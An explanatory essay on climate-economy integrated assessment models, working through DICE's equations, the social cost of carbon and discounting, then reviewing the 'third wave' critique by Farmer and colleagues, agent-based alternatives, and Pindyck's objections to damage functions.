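# The third wave of climate economics: risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty in integrated assessment models

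## What does a standard climate-economy model calculate, and what does it leave uncertain?

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that links the economy and the climate. Its equations describe how economic activity produces greenhouse gases, how the gases warm the planet, and how the warming harms the economy. Governments use IAMs to estimate what a carbon tax or an emissions target would cost and how much harm it would prevent. The usual benchmark is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy, which the American economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. Critics have long argued that DICE and similar models handle uncertainty badly, and in 2015 the economists Farmer, Hepburn, Mealy and Teytelboym called for a "third wave" of models to replace them. To make this dispute easier to follow, this section works through what DICE calculates.

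### One turn of the loop

Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, describe the 2023 version of the model. Most of the parameter values below come from the earlier working paper, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*. The world in DICE is one economy that makes one good, and time moves in steps of five years. Before the climate enters, output Y depends on productivity A, capital K and the labour force L:

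Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

Population and productivity follow paths that the modellers fix in advance. Emissions follow from output:

E = (1 − μ) × (σY + land-use emissions)

Here σ is the carbon intensity of the economy, 0.291 tonnes of carbon dioxide per $1,000 of output in 2020, and μ is the share of emissions that policy eliminates. With world output rounded to $130 trillion, industry would emit about 38 billion tonnes a year without these policy cuts, and land use would add 5.9 billion. Barrage and Nordhaus put μ at about 5% under current policy, which reduces the total to a little under 42 billion tonnes.

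Some of that carbon dioxide stays in the air for a few years and some for millennia. DICE-2023 mimics this by dividing the added carbon among four reservoirs, each of which drains at its own speed:

change in R = ξE − R / (ατ)

R is the content of a reservoir, ξ the share of emissions that enters it and τ its time constant. The factor α grows as the land and oceans fill with carbon and as the planet warms, which slows the draining. Earlier versions of DICE lacked this factor, which matters for large emissions. In a comparison of full carbon-cycle models that Barrage and Nordhaus cite, 30% of a pulse of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a pulse of 5,000 billion tonnes.

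The four reservoirs and the pre-industrial stock of 588 billion tonnes add up to the carbon in the atmosphere, M. This determines the extra heat that the planet retains, in watts per square metre:

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / 588) + the effect of other gases

Because of the logarithm, every doubling of M adds the same 3.93 watts. Temperature then responds in two parts, one for the upper ocean with a lag of about four years and one for the deep ocean with a lag of 236 years. Once both parts have fully responded, each watt has produced 0.324 + 0.440 = 0.764 °C of warming, so a doubling of carbon dioxide has produced 3.93 × 0.764 = 3.0 °C. This 3.0 °C is the climate sensitivity, and DICE uses a single value for it.

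Warming of T degrees destroys a fraction Ω of output, and cutting emissions uses up a further fraction Λ. In 2020 the two are:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

Λ = 0.109 × μ^2.6

The damage function gives a loss of 3.1% of output at 3 °C, a figure that many economists dispute. The abatement cost rises steeply with ambition: eliminating half of all emissions in 2020 would have cost 1.8% of output, and eliminating all of them 10.9%. The coefficient 0.109 falls to 0.027 by 2100 as technology improves, on a timetable that the modellers also fix in advance. What remains is net output, Q = (1 − Λ)(1 − Ω)Y. People consume part of it, C, and invest the rest, which adds to the capital that survives depreciation at the rate δ:

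K(next period) = (1 − δ)K + Q − C

The loop then starts again, with more capital and a warmer planet.

Two things in it are open to choice in every period: how much to consume, and how much to abate. An imagined planner for the whole world picks both, for all periods at once, so as to maximise

W = sum over time of L × c^(1−φ) / (1 − φ) × Π

where c is consumption per person, φ measures how fast an extra dollar loses its worth as people grow richer, and Π is a discount factor that shrinks with time. The planner has perfect foresight. As *Assessing the costs of historical inaction on climate change* (2020) points out, decisions in DICE rest on full knowledge of what abatement will cost in the future and what each level of warming will do.

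On the optimal path in DICE-2023, the world avoids 39% of emissions by 2050 and 84% by 2100. Warming reaches 2.6 °C in 2100, compared with the 3.6 °C that Barrage and Nordhaus project under current policy. This path raises the present value of consumption by about $120 trillion. A policy that holds warming below 2 °C raises it by $107 trillion, so the model gives only a weak reason to prefer the optimal path.

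### The price of one more tonne

Governments mostly want something smaller from the model than a plan for the planet. They want to know how much harm a tonne of carbon dioxide does, so that they can weigh it in the appraisal of a power station or a fuel standard. This is the social cost of carbon (SCC):

SCC = −(∂W/∂E) / (∂W/∂C)

Solving DICE gives a shadow price for each equation along with the best path. A shadow price is how much welfare, W, would change if one unit were added to that equation. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (Cai, 2025) defines the SCC as the shadow price of emissions divided by the shadow price of capital. Capital is output that nobody consumed, so its shadow price also measures what a dollar of consumption is worth. Because W has no natural unit, the SCC divides welfare lost per tonne by welfare gained per dollar, which gives a value in dollars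 per tonne.

The SCC is the amount of extra consumption today that would exactly make up for all the future harm from one more tonne of emissions. For 2020, Barrage and Nordhaus calculate $66 under current policy and $50 along the best path. The figure is lower on the best path because damage grows with the square of temperature, so an extra tonne does less harm in a cooler world. On that path, the planner cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the harm it would do, which is why economists treat the SCC as the right level for a carbon tax.

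### Discounting

Most of the harm from a tonne emitted today lies decades or centuries ahead, and its present value depends heavily on the discount rate r. In DICE this rate follows from the welfare function. Suppose the planner gives up a dollar of consumption now and gets back 1 + r dollars next year. People will by then be richer by a fraction g, so each dollar is worth less to them, by a factor of (1 + g)^−φ. The planner may also care a little less about next year simply because it is later, at a rate ρ, the pure rate of time preference. The exchange leaves welfare unchanged when (1 + r)(1 + g)^−φ = 1 + ρ, and for small rates this is very nearly

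r = ρ + φg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule. The Barrage and Nordhaus working paper uses ρ = 1% and φ = 1.5. With growth of 2% a year, the discount rate is 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4%, and $100 of damage a century from now counts as $2 today. With ρ = 0 and φ = 1, the rate is 2%, and the same damage counts as $14.

| Discount rate | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years | SCC for 2020 in DICE-2023, per tonne of CO₂ |
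|---|---|---|
| 1% | $37 | $485 |
| 2% | $14 | $176 |
| 3% | $5 | $87 |
| 4% | $2 | $49 |
| 5% | $0.80 | $32 |

The SCC figures come from Barrage and Nordhaus and are in 2019 dollars. No other single number in the model changes the result so easily, and the pattern holds well beyond DICE. According to *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* (2025), a statistical analysis of published estimates, raising the rate of pure time preference by one percentage point lowers the SCC by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

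Part of the disagreement over r is ethical. Nordhaus has chosen ρ and φ so that r matches the returns investors earn. Nicholas Stern, who led a review of climate economics for the British government in 2006, argued on ethical grounds for a ρ close to zero and obtained a much higher SCC. In the published version of DICE-2023, Barrage and Nordhaus raise the rate by 2.5 percentage points because they think abatement investments carry about half of the economy's general market risk. They then lower the rate gradually over time because future growth is uncertain. The near-term rate is 4.5%. Risk therefore enters DICE-2023 mainly through the discount rate, while the equations of the loop remain deterministic. Barrage and Nordhaus concede that this simple adjustment cannot fully capture the uncertainties.

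### Cost-benefit and process-based models

DICE is a cost-benefit IAM. Its damage function lets economists compare the cost of abatement with the harm avoided and look for the best policy. For years, they commonly used it alongside two other cost-benefit IAMs, FUND and PAGE. The US government's Interagency Working Group used all three to estimate the SCC for federal regulation, and Stern's review relied on PAGE.

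A process-based IAM, by contrast, calculates a combination of technologies that would meet a climate goal set in advance, such as a limit of 2 °C. It describes energy systems and land use in detail and usually has no damage function. Examples include GCAM, IMAGE, MESSAGE and REMIND. The main users of these models are the research teams of the Integrated Assessment Modeling Consortium. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses the scenarios those teams produce. Cai notes that the scenarios are conditional forecasts without probabilities. They show how the world could stay below 2 °C, but not whether it should or how likely it is to do so.

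The two families of models overlap. Barrage and Nordhaus took the cost of eliminating the last tonne of emissions, $515 in 2050, from a set of process-based models. Researchers can also run DICE with a fixed temperature limit, as in *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* (2025), to find the cheapest way to stay within it.

### Risk, ambiguity, deep uncertainty, structural uncertainty

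Every number in the loop above is open to doubt, and *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) still lists the treatment of uncertainty among the field's unsolved problems. There are different kinds of doubt, and a method that handles one may be useless for another. We can distinguish them by asking how much poorer the world will be if carbon dioxide doubles and stays doubled.

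Suppose first that everybody accepts one probability distribution for climate sensitivity. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives a best estimate of 3 °C and a 66% chance that the true value lies between 2.5 °C and 4 °C. By the DICE formula, 2.5 °C costs 2.2% of output and 4 °C costs 5.5%. The planner does not know which loss will come but does know the odds, and can compute an expected loss as an insurer would. This is *risk*. (Cai uses the word more narrowly, for shocks that strike afresh in each period, and calls a fixed but unknown number such as climate sensitivity "parameter uncertainty".)

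Heal and Millner (2014), in *Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics*, compare several published distributions for climate sensitivity. All of them give a sensitivity below 1 °C a very low probability, and they differ most in the upper tail, where the worst outcomes are. Nobody can say objectively how much weight each should get in an average, because the climate models behind them share many features and rely on related calibration data, so the distributions are not independent evidence. Heal and Millner remark that finding out which model is best would require a second earth to experiment on. Uncertainty about which of several distributions is right is called *ambiguity*.

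If climate sensitivity is very high and doubling atmospheric CO2 brings 5 °C of warming, the DICE formula gives a loss of 8.7% of output. But Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated the formula only for warming of up to 4 °C and warn against using it beyond that. The economist Martin Weitzman suggested a steeper curve, on which 6 °C destroys half of all output, compared with 12.5% under the DICE formula. No economy has experienced such warming, so there is little evidence for choosing between the curves, and people also disagree about how to value the deaths and extinctions it would bring. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* uses the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes, and all three are in dispute for warming this high.

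*Structural uncertainty* is doubt about the form of the equations, whatever numbers go into them. In DICE, warming reduces the level of output. Warming of 3 °C cuts that year's output by 3.1% but does not affect the next year's productivity. Warming might instead slow productivity growth. If it took half a percentage point off growth every year, output after fifty years would be 22% lower, and the loss would still be widening. Changing DICE's damage coefficient, 0.003467, cannot turn an effect on the level of output into an effect on growth. Structural uncertainty becomes deep when people cannot agree on probabilities for the competing equations.

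How much a model's structure matters in practice is contested. Kenneth Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues compared six IAMs in 2018 and, as Cai reports, found that uncertainty about parameters mattered more than differences between the models. However, the comparison could only capture structural differences among those six models.

### Why a thousand runs do not amount to a decision

For decades, economists have used Monte Carlo analysis to handle unknown parameters in DICE, FUND and PAGE. They run the model many times, drawing a new parameter value from a probability distribution each time, and average the results. For most purposes, this is not the same as decision-making under uncertainty, although it looks similar.

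Lemoine and Rudik (2017), in *Managing Climate Change Under Uncertainty*, put the difficulty as a question: who, in such an exercise, is uncertain? In each run the planner knows the climate sensitivity exactly and chooses the best policy for it. Only the modeller, who has yet to decide which value to type in, is in any doubt. Write s for the unknown parameter, p(s) for its probability and e*(s) for the best policy when s is known. The Monte Carlo answer is

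average policy = sum over s of p(s) × e*(s)

A real planner has to choose one policy e before knowing s:

choose e to maximise the sum over s of p(s) × W(e, s)

Sampling optimises and then averages. A decision under uncertainty averages and then optimises, and when the model is non-linear the order matters.

An invented example using DICE's cost curve shows how averaging separate model runs can mislead. Total abatement cost rises with μ^2.6, where μ is the share of emissions eliminated, so the cost of the last tonne avoided rises with μ^1.6. Let that cost be 515 × μ^1.6 dollars, as in 2050, and suppose that a tonne of carbon dioxide does either $20 or $380 of harm, with even odds. A planner who knows that the harm is $20 eliminates 13% of emissions, and one who knows that it is $380 eliminates 83%, for an average of 48%. A planner who must act without knowing the harm expects $200 a tonne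 and eliminates 55%, the same as if the harm were certain to be $200. Uncertainty therefore doesn't change the right choice in this example, but averaging the runs makes it look like a reason to abate less. Average spending over the two runs is also higher, at 31% of the cost of eliminating all emissions, compared with 22% for the planner who doesn't know the harm.

The same thing happens in the full model. Crost and Traeger (2013), in *Optimal climate policy*, compared averaged runs of DICE with a version in which the planner faces uncertain damages in every period. The averages got the size of the effect wrong and could also get its direction wrong. They also gave contradictory advice, with the abatement rate and abatement spending implying opposite policies. Lemoine and Rudik show that the two procedures would agree only if two conditions held. The planner would have to respond to observed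 temperature in later periods just as someone who had always known the climate sensitivity would, and the planner could have no precautionary motive, meaning no wish to hold something back merely because the future is uncertain. The welfare functions in standard IAMs imply such a motive, so the second condition fails.

Monte Carlo runs are still useful for showing which assumptions drive a result and for estimating the value of research. Average welfare over the runs is what the planner could expect if they learned the true parameter before making the first decision. Subtracting the welfare they could expect without that knowledge gives the value of learning it. The objection also largely disappears when the path of emissions is given and nobody is choosing a policy, because averaging the harm from one more tonne over many draws then gives its expected harm. *Comprehensive evidence implies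 a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) uses probabilistic projections of this general kind and reports a mean SCC of $185 a tonne at a near-term discount rate of 2%, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413.

Modellers can even use sampling to choose a policy, if they look for the single emissions path that does best on average over all the draws. Such a path fixes emissions in 2080 today, however much the world has warmed by then. Governments can revise their policies as they learn, and a model that allows for this has to find a rule that sets emissions for every state the climate and the economy might reach, which is a much harder calculation than running DICE a thousand times.

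## What did Farmer, Hepburn, Mealy and Teytelboym argue?

In *A Third Wave in the Economics of Climate Change*, Farmer, Hepburn and colleagues (2015) found eight faults in the models that governments were using, the first of which was poor treatment of uncertainty. Robert Pindyck, an American economist, had already called the output of IAMs "close to useless". Farmer and colleagues thought this might be an overstatement, but they were alarmed that a serious journal could print it. They expected governments to keep using such models anyway, so they asked what better ones would look like.

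The first of the two earlier waves consists of the models that followed the founding of the IPCC and its first report, among them DICE, its regional version RICE, PAGE and FUND. Their builders took most of their tools from economic growth theory and had little data or computing power. Farmer and colleagues refer to a second generation of models, but in their history they don't say when it began or list its members. They describe a proliferation of models, including new cost-benefit models such as WITCH, several dozen process-based ones, and 31 models in the scenario database of the IPCC's 2014 report. The second wave is probably best read as everything built between the first models and 2015. Farmer and colleagues focus their critique on cost-benefit IAMs, which they call policy optimisation models, because these models produce the social cost of carbon.

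### Eight faults

Farmer and colleagues note that if the world emitted about 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total, the best estimate of warming would be 2 °C, but scientists could not rule out a small chance of more than 7 °C. Most modellers respond to this uncertainty by running their IAM with a range of parameter values. Farmer and colleagues object that extreme outcomes may matter so much that average damages are meaningless. They want economists to admit what they don't know and to look for policies that keep options open and can change as evidence comes in.

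Their second complaint is about the representative agent, a single imagined household or firm that stands for all of them. Survey data show that seemingly similar people earn different wages, hold different assets and make different choices, so a population may react to a policy quite differently from its average member. In the electricity sector, for example, one study found that differences in the risks investors and institutions face substantially change the cost and location of emissions cuts. Using a single agent also hides who gains and who loses from a policy, which often determines whether it is politically possible.

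In early versions of DICE, FUND and PAGE, technology improves on a timetable that the modeller sets. Real innovation depends on past innovation, so moving the economy to clean energy costs more when researchers have put more work into fossil energy. Many later models let costs fall with experience, but they usually apply one learning curve to the whole world, as if an improvement made in one country spread everywhere at once. Farmer and colleagues point to the IPCC's 2014 estimate that stabilising greenhouse gases at 580–650 parts per million would reduce consumption in 2100 by 1.2% to 4.4%. The whole range is above zero, which implies that in these models a clean energy system is very unlikely to be cheaper than a dirty one after almost a century of progress. Farmer and colleagues thought this too pessimistic, given how far the costs of computing and communication had fallen in the previous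 century.

They consider the damage function the most serious problem, partly because the other three make it worse. Modellers choose a convex curve more or less arbitrarily, fit it to a few studies, and use it to cover everything from farm yields to lost species. One team reanalysed seven prominent studies of climate impacts to include the uncertainty in the climate projections. The central estimates changed, the ranges became much wider, and the worst cases became substantially worse. In some runs of PAGE, the present value of climate damage comes to a hundred years of current world output.

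Farmer and colleagues then go more briefly through four further faults:

- **Behaviour.** The agents in most cost-benefit IAMs maximise discounted expected utility. Real people mind losing income or a job far more than they value an equal gain, which affects the policies they will accept.
- **Equilibrium.** Markets clear and the economy moves smoothly along one path, although the past century brought long recessions and lasting unemployment. If clean investment pays only when others invest too, expectations about climate policy may fulfil themselves, and the economy could settle in more than one place.
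- **Finance.** Most IAMs contain no banks. They cannot show what happens to a lender when climate policy makes a borrower's coal plant worthless.
- **Testing.** Modellers seldom start an IAM in the past and check whether it reproduces what came next. Cost-benefit IAMs resist this kind of test, because they calculate an optimal policy and no government has ever followed one.

### The parallel with the financial crisis

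Macroeconomists had a similar dispute a few years earlier. Central banks relied heavily on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which forward-looking agents optimise under random shocks and markets clear. Before 2008, these models left out essential parts of the financial system. In *Reflections on the nature of monetary policy non-standard measures and finance theory*, a speech he gave as president of the European Central Bank, Trichet (2010) recalled that policymakers in the crisis "felt abandoned by conventional tools". Farmer and colleagues quote the remark and suggest that the new methods it prompted could also help climate economics.

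They had in mind the agent-based model (ABM), which simulates many different households, firms and banks that follow stated rules and interact. Farmer and Foley's 2009 *Nature* article, *The economy needs agent-based modelling*, described one in which hedge funds borrow from a bank to buy shares. The bank protects itself by capping each fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own wealth. With a cap of 5, for example, a fund with $20 of its own can borrow $80 and hold $100 of shares. If the price falls by 10%, the shares are worth $90, the fund's own wealth is $10, and its leverage rises to 9. To get back to 5, it has to sell $40 of shares, which pushes the price down further and forces other funds to sell. A rule that makes each loan safer can therefore cause a crash. Farmer and Foley report that the simulated prices are statistically very similar to real ones.

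This is a good reason to take ABMs seriously, but it doesn't show that they should replace equilibrium models. In the same speech, Trichet said that central banks did not need to throw out their DSGE models. He warned against relying on any single method and named agent-based modelling as one of several approaches that deserved attention. The parallel is also weaker because climate economists have less data to test their models against. Share prices move every day and crashes recur, so modellers can compare a simulated market with a real one, whereas nobody has records of an economy at 4 °C of warming. Hepburn and Farmer (2020) also compare the two fields in *Less precision, more truth*. They recommend that finance copy climate science's systematic data collection, and they treat climate economics mainly as a lesson in how not to model a complex system.

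### Three ways forward

Farmer and colleagues weigh three responses to the faults. One is to use small, separate models that each isolate one mechanism. Pindyck favours such models, combined with expert opinion. Farmer and colleagues think this work is essential, but say that a collection of small models cannot show how the effects compare in size or how they interact. They add that experts often use IAMs to form their opinions. Farmer and colleagues think IAMs are the reason policymakers regard a carbon price under $10 a tonne as too low and one of $200 as too high.

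A second option is to make the optimising models more sophisticated. Simon Dietz and Nicholas Stern had added endogenous growth and catastrophic damages to DICE, and other economists had added irreversible tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes greatly. This option also includes DSGE models of the climate, which overlap with the extended versions of DICE, since some of them are DICE with random shocks and a planner who learns.

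The third option is to build an agent-based IAM. Farmer and colleagues assume that policy advice needs some integrated framework, so they treat the small models as supplements and compare DSGE models with agent-based models.

### Solving a model and running one

Much of the comparison depends on one technical difference, which is that an economist has to solve a DSGE model but only has to run an ABM. Solving a DSGE model means finding prices and decisions such that every market clears and every agent does the best it can, given what it expects. To run an ABM, the computer applies each agent's rule to that agent's situation at each step, then updates the economy.

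Solving a model is useful for working out what to do under known risks. The agents or the planner in a DSGE model take future shocks into account before they decide, so the solution is a real decision under uncertainty, unlike an average of DICE runs. Farmer and colleagues praise a model by Mikhail Golosov and others that reduces the optimal carbon tax to a formula with three basic parameters. Christian Traeger extended it with a fuller model of the climate and found that uncertainty about climate sensitivity reduces welfare at least 100 to 1,000 times as much as uncertainty about where emitted carbon ends up. He concluded that scientists should focus more on the feedbacks that determine temperature.

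Farmer and colleagues concede that ABMs are poor at finding the best policy. An ABM has no built-in way to search for it, so a modeller can only propose policies, run each of them many times and compare the results, and the number of possible policies is enormous. The runs do show how outcomes vary when parameters and probability distributions change, and statistical methods can then sort them into a few distinct scenarios.

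Because DSGE models have to be solved, they are less able to correct the other three main faults. Economists can divide a DSGE model into regions or sectors, but each of these still behaves as one agent. The firms in an ABM can have their own technologies, debts and strategies, so economists can see which of them a carbon tax would ruin, although building such a model for the entire world economy would be very hard. Both kinds of model can include innovation. But if a technology gets cheaper the more people use it, an economy that runs on clean energy and one that runs on dirty energy may both be equilibria, and a DSGE model with several equilibria is difficult to solve. An ABM avoids this difficulty because it simulates one history without solving for an equilibrium.

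The same constraint affects damages. Traeger had to give his damage function a particular mathematical form to solve the model analytically. Farmer and colleagues reply that evidence should determine the function's shape. In an ABM, a researcher can put an estimate of how heat lowers labour productivity directly into the code that governs firms.

They extend the comparison to the four lesser faults:

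| Fault | DSGE models | Agent-based models |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Can include loss aversion, but for a sector or region as a whole | Each agent can use rules of thumb and learn |
| Equilibrium | The economy returns to it after every shock | It may or may not emerge during a run |
| Finance | Newer versions have banks and credit | Models of leverage, credit rules and business cycles already exist |
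| Testing | Parameters are hard to identify, and modellers add frictions such as sticky prices to fit the data | Modellers can check runs against known patterns, such as the spread of firm sizes, but need a lot of data |

Farmer and colleagues admit that ABMs require more data than other models because they have more parameters to estimate. They answer that leaving a parameter out is an assumption too. A model with one representative household, for example, in effect sets the differences between households to zero without estimating them. This is a fair point, but the data are still missing, and guessing a hundred parameters isn't obviously better than ignoring them. Farmer and colleagues also quote the judgement that most ABMs "do not go beyond a proof of concept" and acknowledge that the models are hard to specify, explain and interpret.

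The comparison between DSGE models and ABMs is somewhat uneven because, in 2015, DSGE models of the climate had results that economists could criticise, while the case for ABMs rested mostly on their record in other fields, such as epidemics, housing and finance.

### ENGAGE and Lagom RegiO

Two early agent-based IAMs illustrate the work available to Farmer and colleagues. *Integrated assessment of mitigation strategies using an agent-based model* (Gerst, Wang and colleagues, 2012) describes the first, ENGAGE. Some firms make machines, others buy the machines to make consumer goods, and workers spend all their wages on those goods. The machine makers do research whose success depends partly on luck, so every run produces a different technological history. A single producer supplies energy and can buy three technologies: a cheap one with high emissions, a "carbon-light" one that also burns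 fossil fuel, and a renewable one that starts out the most expensive.

Gerst and colleagues ran the model 50 times, from 2000 to 2300, under each of four policies. In the baseline, there was no carbon tax, and the carbon-light technology received about twice as much research money as the renewable one. Renewables became competitive only around 2300. Giving all the research money to renewables brought them in much earlier. A carbon tax alone worked about as well, but energy prices were much higher. Renewables spread considerably faster when the government spent the carbon tax revenue on renewable research. Farmer and colleagues report that the same team, in later work with ENGAGE, found this a better use of the revenue than supporting industry or paying rebates to households.

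Roventini (2012), in *Agent-based modeling of climate policy*, describes a full design for ENGAGE with two levels, in which international negotiators have to satisfy firms and households at home. Only a prototype of the domestic level existed. Farmer and colleagues also note that ENGAGE ignored population growth and had only a limited number of representative firms and sectors, which is awkward for a model meant to avoid representative agents.

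Wolf, Fürst and colleagues (2013), in *A multi-agent model of several economic regions*, present the other model, Lagom regiO. Users choose the number of regions and can give the agents in each one different characteristics. Wolf and colleagues wanted to understand which of several possible equilibria an economy ends up in, and whether some climate policies also make it better off. Wages and prices adjust gradually, so workers can be unemployed. This matters for green stimulus programmes because a government can employ idle workers on wind farms without taking them from other production. Lagom regiO included a simple financial system, but by 2015 it had not produced any scenarios.

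### What flexibility cannot supply

In their conclusion, Farmer and colleagues include advances in both DSGE models and ABMs in the third wave, which they say has already begun. They are more hopeful about ABMs, which they say have "huge potential", particularly for estimating damages, while they call DSGE models "a useful but not revolutionary improvement". A stochastic version of DICE therefore counts as third-wave work even if it still assumes an all-seeing planner who optimises. Economists have continued to build such models, including a later stochastic equilibrium model of optimal carbon abatement that Cai cites.

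The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a more flexible model will give credible damage estimates. An ABM's damage function can take any shape, but choosing the right one requires evidence about extreme warming, which is as scarce for an ABM as for DICE. An ABM could start from DICE's damage curve or from Weitzman's steeper one and trace how the loss spreads through firms and banks. If bankruptcies and lost credit add to the loss, the simulation could reveal damage that DICE leaves out, but it could not show which of the two curves is more accurate.

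Farmer and colleagues write that agent-based models need not rely on expected values, because modellers can use Monte Carlo runs to map the range of outcomes, and can try several distributions when they don't know the right one. But if 5% of the runs end in disaster, that figure depends on the inputs and rules the modeller chose. Farmer and Foley had conceded in 2009 that modellers often choose those rules by "common sense and guesswork".

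*Agent-based Integrated Assessment Models* (Naumann-Woleske, 2023), a review of four later models, suggests that the problem remained. Naumann-Woleske credits the models with real progress on inequality and finance, but finds it unclear whether their assumptions about technology are too optimistic or too pessimistic. One of the four bases its damages on DICE so that its builders can compare the two models' estimates of the social cost of carbon. It divides the losses among people according to their wealth, which DICE cannot do, but it still uses the disputed damage curve to calculate total losses.

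ENGAGE had already borrowed from DICE, Nordhaus's model, in 2012. Its experiments use DICE's optimal carbon tax, which rises from almost nothing to $24 a tonne in 2025, $54 in 2050 and $136 in 2100. That path depends on DICE's damage function and its assumption of perfect foresight. Gerst and colleagues present the borrowing as an advantage because ENGAGE can test whether a policy designed for a perfectly informed planner still works among firms and households that know much less. That is a sensible use of an ABM, but it requires an optimising model to produce the policy first.

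## Are the standard models' numbers arbitrary?

Robert Pindyck called IAMs "close to useless" but supports a carbon tax. In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), he compares cutting emissions to buying insurance against a catastrophe. He disputes that a model can show how high the tax should be, because the modeller chooses the inputs that largely determine the answer. Nordhaus's 2008 analysis implied a social cost of carbon (SCC) of about $20 a tonne or less, while Stern's review implied more than $200. Pindyck argues that swapping their assumptions would have given Stern a low SCC and Nordhaus a much higher one.

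### Pindyck's case

The discount rate explains most of that gap. If consumption grows by 2% a year, Nordhaus's parameters give a rate of 5.5% and Stern's a rate of about 2%. Pindyck thinks economists have no special authority to choose between them. He imagines John, who saves for the education of grandchildren not yet born, and Jane, who has the same income but spends it on sports cars and expensive wine. Many people would call John more ethical, but economic theory provides no basis for judging whether they are right.

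A follow-up, *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015), goes too far in saying that people hardly need a model once they agree on a discount rate. The US government's Interagency Working Group ran DICE, FUND and PAGE with the same discount rates and economic scenarios, and *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Metcalf and Stock, 2017) calls the differences between the models' estimates striking. FUND's estimates were much lower on average because its damages are lower at every temperature.

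Pindyck also doubts that anyone can pin down climate sensitivity. Warming sets off feedbacks, such as melting ice and extra water vapour, that cause more warming. A simple formula captures the difficulty:

climate sensitivity = λ / (1 − f)

Here λ is the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause without feedbacks, and f is the strength of the feedbacks. If λ is 1.2 °C, an f of 0.6 gives 3 °C, 0.7 gives 4 °C and 0.8 gives 6 °C, so a small error in f can cause a large error in the estimated sensitivity. When Pindyck wrote, the published distributions gave, on average, about a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7 °C. This part of his critique has since weakened. The IPCC's 2021 assessment narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4 °C, and Bilal and Stock (2025), in *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change*, consider the remaining uncertainty small compared with the uncertainty about growth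 and damages.

### The damage curve

Pindyck's most serious charge is that most damage functions are "completely made up". In 2008 Nordhaus supported his curve by citing an IPCC estimate that 4 °C of warming would cost 1–5% of output. The IPCC had taken that range from a survey of IAMs, so his argument was partly circular. Richard Tol, who developed FUND, introduced some of its damage equations with the words "The assumed model is".

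Three published curves show how much depends on this choice. In DICE-2016, the fraction of output lost at a warming of T degrees is 0.00236 × T². DICE-2023 has the same form with a coefficient of 0.003467. (Barrage and Nordhaus describe the new coefficient as almost twice the old one, but it is only 47% larger than 0.00236.) Weitzman's curve has an extra term that hardly matters at first and later dominates:

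loss = 1 − 1 / [1 + (T / 20.46)² + (T / 6.081)^6.754]

| Warming | DICE-2016 | DICE-2023 | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 8.9% |
| 5 °C | 5.9% | 8.7% | 25% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 50% |

Up to 3 °C, Weitzman's losses are slightly smaller than those in DICE-2023. At 6 °C they are four times as large, because Weitzman chose the extra term to match his judgement of how bad such a world would be. Pindyck considers it meaningless to put 5 °C or 7 °C into any of these formulas.

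Pindyck also thinks Monte Carlo runs don't help. A modeller who draws DICE's damage coefficient at random still assumes that damage grows with the square of temperature. If it grew with the cube instead, a curve through the same 2.1% loss at 3 °C would reach 17% at 6 °C, twice the DICE-2016 figure. Pindyck also took three plausible distributions for future warming, gave them the same mean and variance, and found that they implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid the warming.

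For moderate warming, "completely made up" is too strong, at least for the current version of DICE. Of its 3.1% loss at 3 °C, 1.6 points come from a synthesis of published studies and 1 point from a study of tipping points. Barrage and Nordhaus acknowledge that the other 0.5 points, about a sixth of the total, are their own judgement, added because the published studies generally omit biodiversity loss, ocean acidification, extreme events and social unrest.

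Other critics drew different conclusions from the same lack of knowledge. Weitzman showed that, under some assumptions, the expected loss from climate change is infinite. Stern objected that damage functions leave out many of the possible impacts, including the catastrophic ones. He, Joseph Stiglitz and Charlotte Taylor added in *The economics of immense risk, urgent action and radical change* (2022) that IAMs exaggerate the cost of acting. Markets also fail in research, lending and infrastructure, and a climate policy that corrects some of those failures could pay for part of itself.

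### The defence

Defenders of IAMs seldom claim that the numbers are precise. *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling* (Nordhaus 2011) lists the discount rate, uncertainty and the SCC among the field's open questions. Defenders mainly argue that a model combines knowledge from several fields in one consistent framework and makes its assumptions open to inspection. Nordhaus publishes DICE on his website, so a critic who disagrees with the damage coefficient can change it and run the model again.

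Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, adds that much of the uncertainty reflects gaps in scientific understanding, which no other way of building a model would remove. Pindyck agrees that the gaps exist but objects that a large computer model hides them. He compares IAMs with the *Limits to Growth* simulations of the 1970s, which projected economic collapse as natural resources ran out. He says the public trusted those simulations partly because they needed a computer. Nordhaus had attacked them at the time in an article subtitled "Measurement Without Data".

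The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Pindyck thinks economists learned a great deal from the early versions of DICE about how emissions, warming and welfare are related, and Weyant has published a paper called *Economic Models Provide Insights Not Numbers*. But regulators do need numbers, and Metcalf and Stock begin their defence of the models with that need.

They recall how American agencies valued the harm from carbon dioxide before the agencies had a common figure. In 2006 the agency that sets fuel economy standards decided that the harm was too uncertain to value, and left it out. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2008, ruling that the value was "certainly not zero". The agency then proposed $7 a tonne, the average of a $14 estimate of global harm and a value of zero for harm to the United States. A few months later it used $33 for global harm and $2 for harm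 to the United States. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), meanwhile, was using global values of $40 and $68.

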